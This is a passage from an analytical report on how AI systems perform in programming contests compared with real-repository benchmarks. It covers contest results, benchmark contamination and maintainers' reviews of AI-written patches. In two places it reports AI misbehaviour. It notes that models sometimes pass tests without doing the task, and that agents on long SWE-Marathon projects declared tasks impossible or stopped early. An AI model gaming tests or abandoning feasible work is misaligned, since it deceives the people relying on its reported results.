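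An outside test shows the same sensitivity. The Decoder reported that Alejandro Cuadron, a researcher, measured o1 at about 30% on SWE-bench Verified, far below OpenAI's 48.9%, and attributed the difference to the testing method. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about half of the tasks in Cuadron's test, though it may have had an advantage because it was used to help develop the procedure. On Astra, Xing and colleagues found that Sonnet and o1 each passed about 75% of test cases on average. Unlike o1, Sonnet did not reason at length before answering, so there were clearly other ways to become good at this kind of work.

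The models were also improving at almost everything else. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while o1-preview solved 44.6% and o1 solved 74.4%. Their scores on a set of very hard science questions were 50.6%, 73.3% and 77.3%. The same RL and additional computation probably raised all of these scores and those on SWE-bench Verified together. From the AIME and SWE-bench Verified scores, one could argue just as well that mathematics training had improved the models' repository work.

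The improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion. Both models used Agentless, and o1-preview had no training with file-editing tools that could explain its lead. It solved 8.1 points more of SWE-bench Verified, or about 40 more of the 500 issues, and gained ten points on Astra, or six or seven tasks. Reasoning training therefore probably helped with repository issues. But OpenAI has not published the mix of mathematics, science and programming problems in that training, so nobody can work out how much of the gain came from contest problems.

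The step to o3 is larger but harder to interpret. Besides the differences in compute and tools, later models may have been trained on some of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. The scores are also no longer much use for comparing new models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a top score of 97% as of September 2026, and the company has stopped running the benchmark on new releases.

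OpenAI could have run a much better experiment by testing o1 and o1-ioi on SWE-bench Verified with the same harness and without o1-ioi's selection procedure. o1-ioi is o1 with extra RL focused on programming, especially hard contest-style problems, so the comparison would have shown how that training affected repository work. The paper reports no score for o1-ioi on either software test.

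## AI systems that beat every human contestant, 2025–2026

In June 2025, when o3's rating of 2724 was already public, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) disputed reports that language models could outperform elite human programmers. The team, which included medallists from international contests, gave 20 models recent contest problems to solve in a single attempt, without outside tools. Every model scored 0% on the hard problems. By August 2026, AI systems had outscored every human entrant at the ICPC World Finals, the IOI and both finals held by AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. These systems included both general models and contest specialists.

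### What the zero measured

Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI as the contests took place, before anyone posted solutions online. They sorted them by difficulty on the Codeforces scale, where a contestant whose rating equals a problem's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Problems up to 2000 counted as easy, those above 3000 as hard, and the rest as medium. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The researchers estimated its rating at 2116, which would put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants.

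A score of zero is roughly what a rating of 2116 predicts. The Elo formula, treating the problem as the opponent, gives a contestant with that rating about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and less for anything harder. The 20 models also did not include o3, which had already solved a problem rated 3400 using heavy sampling.

The study found that the models did well on problems that need known techniques or long derivations, and badly on problems that depend on a single observation. One example of the second kind is a game on a row of red and blue cells. Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white. Bob does the same with blue, and whoever cannot move loses. The program must say who wins on rows of up to 500,000 cells. If one colour has more cells, its player wins. If the numbers are equal, only the lengths of the alternating stretches matter,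 and a table worked out for short stretches soon starts to repeat every 34 cells. Anyone who notices this can write the program in about twenty lines. Most models had ratings below 1500 on problems of this kind.

The medallists also went line by line through 125 failed submissions from o3-mini and 125 from people with similar ratings. The model's mistakes were mostly in the idea behind the program, and it was relatively strong at writing the code. Zheng and colleagues attributed the models' high scores more to precise implementation and access to tools than to superior reasoning.

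Scores on the benchmark are now much higher. In single attempts, Ficek and colleagues measured 83.8% for GLM 5.2 across all difficulties, and they raised the score of Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter model from 17.6% to 71.6% by training it on contest problems. These totals don't show how the models did on the hard problems. The original 584 problems had an average difficulty of 1827 with a standard deviation of 822, so if the difficulties are roughly bell-shaped, about 8% lie above 3000, and a model could score 83.8% without solving any of those.

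Ratings are a better guide. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a leaderboard that collects published results, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at a rating of 2887. Under the Elo formula, that rating implies about a one in three chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and about a 3% chance of solving one rated 3500. Leading models almost certainly no longer score zero on very hard problems, but the best evidence on those problems comes from live contests.

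### General models at the ICPC finals

St Petersburg State University solved 11 of the 12 problems to win the 2025 World Finals, held in Baku in September. The final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025) shows that the team solved Problem G in minute 298 of 300, after two rejected attempts. The University of Tokyo came second with ten problems. None of the 139 teams solved Problem C.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad on the method. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The judges accepted the first submission for 11 problems, all of which GPT-5 had answered correctly. The experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission. The models could run code but had no internet access. OpenAI had not trained any of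 them specifically for the ICPC, and Rohaninejad said it had not built a harness for the contest.

Google entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved ten problems, eight of them in 45 minutes. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) explains that several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran code to test it, and improved it using all the attempts. Tokyo also solved ten problems, but its total time was 1,116 minutes and Gemini's was 677, which would have placed Gemini second.

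Gemini solved Problem C, one of its ten, within half an hour. The task was to set the ducts in a network so that liquid fills a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, a number that sets how much its share of the flow counts. Once the priorities are fixed, a standard method called dynamic programming finds the best settings by building them up from smaller parts of the network.

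By the minimax theorem, the right priorities are those that make the best achievable flow as small as possible, which roughly means giving weight to the reservoirs that are hardest to fill. The flow varies with the priorities like the height of a bowl, with a single lowest point, so a program can find that point by comparing two positions, discarding the part of the range that cannot contain it, and repeating. The hard part of Problem C is seeing that priorities help at all. Three months earlier, Zheng and colleagues had found models weak at this kind of step.

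Accounts differ on how closely OpenAI's conditions matched the students'. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), the company said they were the same, with the standard problem set, five hours, and an official judge. But a commenter in a Codeforces thread started by jonathanirvings quoted an announcement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Google's system worked online under ICPC rules and started ten minutes after the students. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted but did not examine the system that produced them.

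Another contestant in the thread asked how many solutions the systems had generated before choosing one. Neither company gave a number in its announcement. Codesota lists GPT-5 at 2176 on LiveCodeBench Pro, barely above o4-mini-high, so OpenAI probably gave it much more computation at the ICPC than it had on the benchmark, or chose from many attempts.

As with o3, a general model may still have had extensive training on contest problems. Lin and Cheng write that Google used reinforcement learning on some of the hardest problems coders have faced.

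There is no newer result from the World Finals. ICPC has scheduled the 2026 edition, in Dubai, for 4 to 9 April 2027.

### Five problems in Tokyo

Each year AtCoder invites a small group of the world's strongest contestants to its World Tour Finals. One division has algorithmic problems with exact answers, and the other is a heuristic contest. OpenAI sponsored the July 2026 finals and entered a system in both divisions as an exhibition. AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who won a division and beat OpenAI's system.

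OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the seven-hour algorithm final and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human entrants scored 4,300, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to compete in this division.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) follows the contest through posts by Przemysław Dębiak, a leading contestant known as Psyho. After two hours, OpenAI's system had made several failed attempts at Problems D and E, and no human had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours and E later. Dębiak commented that AI used to either find a solution quickly or get nowhere, and that it had now moved beyond this.

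Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, had expected the system to solve everything, but said D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. On earlier contests the system had usually finished in under an hour. He described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small harness that let it use more computation during the contest. The system had no internet access. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

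The system did not solve the problems in order of their difficulty for people. C and E were the only problems that none of the 12 finalists solved, so at least one person solved D. The system needed about three hours for D but solved C as quickly as A and B. Dębiak also noted that problems in these finals take a lot of thought but are fairly easy to implement. They are therefore a good test of the weakness that Zheng and colleagues had identified, and the system now led the best people in the world on them by a wide margin.

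### GrandCode's three Codeforces rounds

AI systems built for contests were beating every human contestant at about the same time. In March 2026, GrandCode finished first in three live Codeforces rounds within nine days. Li and colleagues at the company DeepReinforce (a different group from AlphaCode's) built it on Qwen 3.5, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

GrandCode combines several trained models. One proposes a hypothesis about a problem and tests it on small cases before another writes a full solution. On one Codeforces problem, the system hypothesised that a key quantity equalled the longest distance between the first and last appearance of the same value in a list. It tested this on small random lists, much as o3 had tested its programs, and returned any mismatch to the model with a request for a better hypothesis. A third model summarises long chains of reasoning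 so that later steps can use them.

The system also writes test inputs meant to break its own programs, and keeps those on which two candidate solutions disagree. Li and colleagues checked the generated tests on 50 Codeforces problems. On 42 problems, solutions that passed the basic generated tests also passed the official hidden tests. More adversarial inputs raised this number to 48, and feedback from failed submissions raised it to 50.

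Training such a system is slow because an attempt may go through several rounds of debugging before it earns a final score. The researchers therefore updated the model whenever an intermediate stage earned a score and corrected the update later. If a stage scored 0.3 and the whole attempt ended at 1, the correction was the difference, 0.7, scaled against other attempts at the same problem. On harder contest problems, GrandCode continued this kind of training during the round, using the results of its checks on the problem it was solving.

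GrandCode's three wins are weaker evidence than they first appear because two of the rounds were in Division 2, which Codeforces intends for lower-rated contestants. The third, Round 1088, was open to both divisions, and GrandCode finished all the problems in an hour and 41 minutes, with 50 minutes to spare.

Codeforces also restricts AI-generated solutions and removes accounts it suspects of using them. The team competed under ordinary account names and, for each official score, held back all its solutions until the human contestants had nearly finished. In Round 1088, this delay reduced GrandCode's score from 16,511 to 15,008, which was still the highest. The 16,511 figure comes from solutions the team submitted separately as soon as each was ready, and it excludes penalties for repeated attempts across those submissions. Codeforces did not supervise the run, so all information about how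 GrandCode worked during the rounds comes from its developers.

### How Nvidia's system beat the IOI field

At IOI 2025, an OpenAI system came sixth when ranked with the 330 human contestants, The Decoder reports. A year later, Nvidia's specialized model outscored every human contestant. Ficek and colleagues ran their detailed tests on the small model described in the first section, but for the live run they used Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, a much larger model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token.

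They collected their 22,000 training problems from 16 families of contests over two decades and from online contest sites. Each problem came with tests and known solutions, and the researchers dropped problems whose tests gave inconsistent verdicts. In the general version of the pipeline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another Chinese company, wrote 477,642 traces (worked solutions with their reasoning). Some traces started from an existing program and improved it, so the student model would also learn to revise.

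The team trained Ultra-CC only by imitation, because reinforcement learning on a model of that size required more computation than they had. The model was already strong, and fine-tuning raised its single-attempt score on the IOI 2025 problems only slightly, from 45.5% to 50.7%.

Repeated submission added much more, taking Ultra-CC to an average of 502 out of 600 over five rounds of ten scored submissions, a method the researchers call GenCorrect. To choose the ten programs for each round, GenCorrect compares their text, whereas AlphaCode grouped programs by their output. GenCorrect begins with a program that compiles and looks complete, then repeatedly adds the one least like any already chosen, because submitting different approaches reveals more about a problem than submitting versions of the same one.

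The model receives the subtask scores, several earlier programs that it may borrow from or ignore, and a prompt to choose one unsolved subtask and concentrate on it. Ultra-CC, the larger model, trailed the small model by 344 points to 361 after one round but led by 34 after five. It apparently made better use of the feedback.

For the live run in August 2026, the team used the 2025 problems to choose several changes:

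- **A new teacher.** GLM 5.2 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on IOI 2025 and wrote shorter answers. Training on its traces instead raised Ultra-CC's single-attempt score from 50.7% to 59.4%.
- **A faster, less accurate model.** The team stored the model's numbers at lower precision and had it predict several tokens at a time. It then wrote 3.7 times as fast, but its score fell to 52.8%.
- **A larger last round.** The system wrote 1,000 programs per problem in the fifth round instead of 200. It ran them on 100 test inputs that it had generated itself and used a scoring script, also its own work, to choose the final ten.

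The larger last round brings back much of what OpenAI had built for o1-ioi and then dropped for o3. The team relied so heavily on making many attempts that it gave up nearly seven percentage points of accuracy per attempt to run faster and fit more attempts into the time limit.

The system ran on up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and scored 535.4. The best of the nearly 400 contestants in Tashkent, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports Xu's score. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard procedure five times on the same problems, and the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with an average of 521.7. At least one of the five runs would therefore have lost to Xu. The live score is well within the range of these runs, so it is hard to tell whether the special last round helped.

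It is also unclear how much the specialist training mattered. GLM 5.2, the general model used as Ultra-CC's teacher, still scored higher than Ultra-CC in single attempts. The researchers report GenCorrect results only for their own two models, so GLM 5.2 might have done as well or better with the same five rounds. They evaluated their models only on contest problems and caution that their findings "may not generalize beyond competitive programming". The paper gives no evidence on whether this training helps or harms a model's work in repositories.

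### Contests with no exact answer

Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes an agent that the Japanese company entered in an open AtCoder heuristic contest in May 2025. The agent placed 21st among about 1,000 people. In a heuristic contest, contestants write a working program early and spend hours improving it, keeping the changes that raise the score. This resembles how engineers tune real software more than the search for one exact method does.

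Two months later, OpenAI's system competed in the 2025 heuristic final, which gave contestants ten hours for one problem. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025) reports that the system led for much of the day, but Dębiak overtook it and won by about 9.5%, with 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion. The system beat the other ten finalists. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the model as specially adapted, while Understanding AI describes an internal model trained to be especially good at reasoning, so it is unclear whether the system was a specialist. Dębiak, who used to work at OpenAI, had hardly slept during three days of contests.

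Sakana AI's agent then won one of AtCoder's open heuristic contests against 804 people. The agent used leading models from several companies, and Sakana AI put the computing cost at $1,300. That cost suggests that winning such a contest does not always take a data centre, though the field was much weaker than at a World Tour final.

In 2026, AtCoder spread the heuristic final over two days. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* allowed unlimited submissions at least five minutes apart, except overnight. After the contest, AtCoder ran each entrant's last valid program on new inputs, so fitting a program to the inputs used for the provisional ranking gave no advantage. Understanding AI reports that the organisers had also chosen a problem designed to help humans succeed.

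OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division.

These results extend the machines' lead to problems that reward long experimentation, though heuristic contests are still closed domains.

### What "superhuman" means in these results

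AtCoder's finals are the strongest evidence that AI has passed the best human contest programmers, because those programmers compete in them. ICPC teams are made up of university students. IOI contestants are still at school, so Xu, the best contestant at IOI 2026, isn't necessarily the best contest programmer in the world.

In most of these contests, the AI systems had the same time limits and submission rules as the human contestants. The rules do not limit computation in the same way, and there was little reason for them to when every entrant was a person at one computer. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe their result as a comparison of systems under equal time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

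Four rounds of 200 programs and one of 1,000 make 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 for the whole IOI. Ultra-CC averaged about 84,000 tokens per attempt on the 2025 problems. If attempts in the live run were about as long, it would have produced roughly 900 million tokens in ten hours. Most of them would have been reasoning for programs the system never submitted. If all 760 chips ran throughout, the run would have used 7,600 chip-hours.

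The underlying model reached superhuman scores only as part of a system that could write thousands of programs and learn from the judge's verdicts. With single attempts, the fast version that Nvidia ran live averaged 52.8% on the 2025 problems, or about 317 points, when a gold medal took 438.3. OpenAI's entries may also have depended on such a system to some degree, but the company has not said how much computation they used.

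None of this makes the victories unfair. Nobody knows how to convert chip-hours into a person's effort, so a tournament that tried to equalise them would have to make up a conversion rate. But it does affect what we can expect from the same systems elsewhere. Extra computation is so useful in a contest because the problem statement contains what a system needs to check its own work. GrandCode could work out correct answers for small cases from the statement alone, and Nvidia's system could write its own test inputs and scoring script. An issue like the one about the calendar program doesn't contain enough information for a system to check its patches, however many it produces.

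## Resolving issues in real repositories: SWE-bench and its successors

New issues rarely come with a way to check a fix. But developers often write tests when they fix an issue, and those tests can then be used to check other fixes for it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, used this method to turn 2,294 old issues from 12 Python projects into tasks for language models. Most later repository benchmarks use the same method or a version meant to correct its flaws.

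### How a merged change becomes a task

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of the method. It starts from pull requests, which are sets of changes that contributors submit to a project.

1. The software looks for a merged pull request that says it resolves an issue and that adds or changes tests.
2. It takes a copy of the repository from just before the change and splits the change in two. The test patch contains the changes to test files, and the solution patch contains everything else.
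3. A language model works out how to install the project and run its tests. The software saves the result as a container, a sealed environment that behaves the same on any machine.
4. The software adds the test patch to the old code and runs all the project's tests. Then it adds the solution patch and runs them again.
5. It repeats this three times and drops any task whose results vary.
6. Three language models read the issue, and the task survives only if all three think it says enough for someone to write a fix.

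Every task needs at least one fail-to-pass test, which fails without the solution patch and passes with it. Pass-to-pass tests pass both with and without the patch, and they check that a change hasn't broken what already worked.

The model gets the old repository and the text of the issue, but not the solution patch or the fail-to-pass tests. After the model finishes editing, the grading software adds those tests and runs them. The task counts as resolved only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests succeed, so a patch that fixes the fault but breaks one old test scores nothing.

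### One Django issue, from report to verdict

Task 11999 in SWE-bench's Django set is a typical small one. Django is a Python framework for building websites. Suppose an online shop stores each order's status as a single letter, with "S" for shipped. Django automatically gives the order a method called get_status_display, which turns the "S" into the word "Shipped". A developer who wants different wording can write their own method with the same name. In the issue, a user reported that Django was overwriting such methods with its own.

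In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed an AI agent through this task. The agent listed the files, searched the database code for method names like the one in the issue, and immediately found two files that contained them. One contained the faulty line, which installed Django's method without checking whether the developer had already written one. The fix was to add that check. The whole task took 37 actions.

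A fail-to-pass test for this fault has to define a class with its own display method, call the method, and confirm that it returns the developer's wording. The test fails on the old code and passes once the check is added. Existing tests cover the ordinary case, where the developer hasn't written a display method and Django should supply one, and they also pass with the check in place. If the agent had deleted the faulty line instead, the new test would have passed but the existing ones would have failed, and the verdict would have been "unresolved".

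This issue is much easier to settle than the calendar one. Anyone who reads it can see that Django should leave the developer's method alone, so nobody needs to ask the user what they meant.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Early systems did badly on SWE-bench. SWE-agent, one of the first harnesses made for this kind of work, resolved 12.5% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, the screened set of 500 tasks on which OpenAI later tested o1 and o3.

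These 500 tasks are a narrow sample of software engineering. Willison counted 231 from Django and 75 from SymPy, a mathematics library. Deng and colleagues found that 161 of the 500 need changes to only one or two lines.

GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of Verified in 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on Willison's chart in early 2026, resolved 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness that gives a model little more than a command line. By June, Anthropic was reporting 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to R&D World (2026).

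OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark for its leading models in February 2026 because some tests rejected correct patches and models had seen the tasks and their solutions in training. These problems make each other worse. If a test demands a detail the issue never mentions, a model can pass only by guessing or remembering it, so a score close to 100% on such a benchmark suggests that the model remembers solutions.

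### How much of the score is memory

Chen and colleagues tested for memorization in two ways. In the first experiment, they gave a model the identifying number of a Verified task and a few fragments of its issue, with no access to the repository. They revealed more fragments in each round, then had human experts look for anything in the answer that the model could not have taken from the prompt. Every model they tested showed clear evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, the model could produce actual lines of the patch or details of the tests.

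The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function. Someone who knows Django well could often do that from part of an issue, so I would put more weight on the 18%.

In the second experiment, the researchers disguised the repositories. They reworded the issues, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code around each fault so that it looked different but behaved the same. They also renamed each project's own files, classes and functions consistently, so that Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. A translation layer changed the names in the agent's commands back to the real ones, so the project ran as before. After reordering or rewriting code, the researchers reran the tests to confirm that the fault was still there and everything else still worked.

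| Model | Original Verified | Disguised | Increase in actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

Gemini's score fell the most, possibly because it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. Most of the drop came from renaming, which on its own lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered them by two points at most. On the disguised Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch, because it could no longer search for the familiar names. For the two models whose actions the researchers broke down, over 80% of the extra actions were used to navigate the code.

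Renaming could make code harder for anyone to read, since "Ledger" describes a database query less clearly than "Query" does. The researchers therefore ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after its release. It resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, but a loss proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The number of actions the model took is better evidence. With the disguise, it rose by 8% on the new tasks and by 76% on Verified, so the disguise mostly hurt where the code was already familiar to the model.

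Familiarity with a codebase differs from having memorised an answer. Human maintainers also find faults faster in code they know, and this isn't considered cheating. But because of this familiarity, a Verified score probably overstates how well these models would do on a private codebase, by around 6 to 14 points. The study did not include the leading models of late 2026, which may depend on memory more or less than these do.

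### Longer, newer and larger tasks

Deng and colleagues chose the projects in SWE-Bench Pro to try to keep its tasks out of AI training data. The benchmark has 731 public tasks and 858 secret ones from projects with copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. They hoped these licences would deter AI companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from private codebases that they bought from startups. They left out the smallest changes, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files.

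In 2025 GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the startups' tasks. The difference could come from memorization of the public tasks or from messier code at the startups. By June 2026 Fable 5 had reached 80.0% on the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. If so, a model that failed all the broken tasks could score at most 70%, so Fable 5 must have passed at least a third of them, either because their tests checked too little or because it supplied details that the request left out.

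DeepSWE, which the startup Datacurve released in May 2026, deals with leaks more directly. It contains 113 new feature requests for 91 active projects in five languages, along with solutions and tests. According to the research group Epoch AI, the tasks were written from scratch and the solutions were never added to the projects, so no model could have learned the answers from the projects' public histories before the benchmark came out. The requests are about half as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro but require much more code. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that the reference solutions add 668 lines on average.

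Switching to DeepSWE affected models' scores very differently. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, but a June copy of the DeepSWE leaderboard, *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, gives it 12%. GPT-5.5's score rose from 58.6% to 67%. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four cheaper models that score 69.6% to 97.0% on Verified and 24.3% to 63.4% on DeepSWE. These drops don't measure memorisation, because DeepSWE's tasks are bigger as well as newer.

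In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 projects that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and give the agent two to ten hours for each. One project is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running programs across many machines, in another programming language. Others are to build a C compiler, a working copy of the chat service Slack, or a spreadsheet like Excel. For some of the product copies, an AI agent also operates the finished interface as a user would, and the score is the lower of the results from this check and the ordinary tests.

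The researchers ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task. None passed more than 30% of its attempts. The agents often checked their work poorly, declared a task impossible, or stopped too early.

Mehta and colleagues report results on all three benchmarks for one open model, Kimi K2.7 Code. It scored 60.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and 31.0% on DeepSWE. Its failures on DeepSWE were mostly near-misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the new feature. The model completed one of the 20 SWE-Marathon tasks, and five after the company Surge AI trained it further.

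This kind of scoring greatly lowers scores on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each requirement right 97% of the time and its errors are independent. It would complete 74% of tasks with ten requirements but only 5% of tasks with a hundred. The same small error rate can therefore produce a high score on short tasks and a low score on very large ones.

### The latest scores

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 all came out in the autumn of 2026. The scores below belong to slightly older models.

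| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | Score | Harness | Reported in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 97.0% | mini-SWE-agent | October |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | Anthropic's own set-up | June |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public) | 731 | Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | Anthropic's own set-up | June |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public) | 731 | GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | OpenAI's own set-up | June |
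| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI's own set-up | September |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | mini-SWE-agent | September |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | Claude Fable 5 | 70% | mini-SWE-agent | June |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Best of 13 combinations | under 30% | Several | June |

The GPT-6 Astra score comes from InfoQ (2026), and the Gemini 3.8 Flash score comes from LLM Reference, which ranks that model ninth. The two scores differ by a third of one task, so the models are tied.

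Small differences between rows with different harnesses mean very little. Scores can differ widely even with the same harness. *SWE-at-Scale* reports 69.6% on Verified for GPT-5.4-mini, while *Schrödinger's Code Repository* reports 46.8%, though both used mini-SWE-agent with a limit of 250 actions. Some other difference, perhaps how long the model was allowed to reason, caused the 23-point gap.

Another way to compare models is to run each in its own company's harness. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does this for an index of coding-agent performance. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with a score of 70 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra scored 67 in OpenAI's Codex.

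### Where the gap with contests has closed

The gap has almost disappeared for short, clearly described issues. Even cheap models now resolve over 90% of SWE-bench Verified, and subtracting 14 points for memorized solutions would still leave them far above any model from 2024.

DeepSWE is more convincing, because its authors wrote the solutions themselves. GPT-6 Astra completes about three quarters of the features in the benchmark. GLM 5.2's single attempts at the IOI 2025 problems earned 66.0% of the points. The models and scoring rules differ, so these results can't be ranked against each other, but they give little support to the idea that adding a specified feature to a real codebase is now much harder for AI than solving an olympiad problem.

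AI systems still do worse on very large projects than in contests. Contest systems have solved every problem at an ICPC final and at an AtCoder final, while no combination in the SWE-Marathon study passed a third of its attempts. The strongest models in that study were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and their successors will probably do better. The comparison is also uneven, because the contest results relied on heavy computation and, in Nvidia's case, repeated submissions, whereas a repository score normally counts single attempts.

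The best model at mathematics is not the best at repository work either, though the margin is small. On Epoch AI's combined indices, GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

### Closing the work again

Repository benchmarks turn open work into closed tasks by selecting those that tests can score. Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 580,000 merged changes that had a linked issue and tests, and ended with 32,079 tasks, or roughly one in 18. They dropped some for practical reasons, such as software that would not install, and others because the issue was unclear, which is what makes the calendar issue difficult.

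The 580,000 already exclude reports that the maintainers declined to act on and changes that nobody wrote tests for. Every task therefore has an answer that the project accepted, and a model never has to reject a request as a bad idea. The repository does not change while the model works, and the container can be deleted after grading, so errors in the code don't affect users and no maintainer has to maintain it.

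In Lehman's terms, the benchmark builders have cut an S-program out of an E-program, with the tests as its specification. A high score shows skill at the repository work that people can close in this way. That work is real, substantial and worth money, but the scores don't measure how much of an engineer's job it covers. Models also sometimes pass the tests without doing the task, so a pass is imperfect evidence of skill even at this kind of work.

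SWE-Marathon's projects are large but also closed. Its C compiler has to match GCC, an existing compiler, on 896 tests, and 68,186 tests compare a programming tool for Java with an existing one. Whenever the written request is vague, the existing program's behavior determines what the new one should do. o3 similarly checked a fast program against a slow one, but it had to write the slow one itself.

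Some newer benchmarks restore part of what the selection removed. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), each task is a chain of large requests, and each step starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one. A careless early design can cause trouble later, as it does for real maintainers. The steps have budgets of several hours and reference solutions of up to tens of thousands of lines. Each request is still well defined because the designers need to grade it accurately.

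Senior SWE-Bench, from the company Snorkel, keeps the tests and adds a judgement of design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports two scores for each model. The basic score excludes design, while the "tasteful" score also requires a solution to satisfy a judge of taste and the design preferences written for that task. GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 on the basic score, 56.8% to 46.5%, but trails it on the tasteful score, 15.9% to 29.1%.

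## When code that passes its tests is judged by people

Besides checking that a change works, a project's maintainers look for tests of the new behaviour, documentation in the project's usual form, and code that the next person can follow. Few of these demands are easy to check automatically, so researchers have asked people to review AI-written patches as maintainers would. Other researchers have measured how much more developers and companies produce with AI. When the results are worse than the test scores suggest, the cause may be faulty code, a misunderstanding of what people wanted, or the work that remains after the code is written.

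### Eighteen issues and no mergeable patch

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review on 18 issues from two open-source projects. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Fifteen of the issues came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each. METR gave the issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, and scored its patches with hidden tests the human authors had written for their own solutions.

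The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then chose one attempt per issue at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand. None was ready to merge, and each had at least three of the five kinds of fault the staff looked for.

| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
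| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 | 2 |

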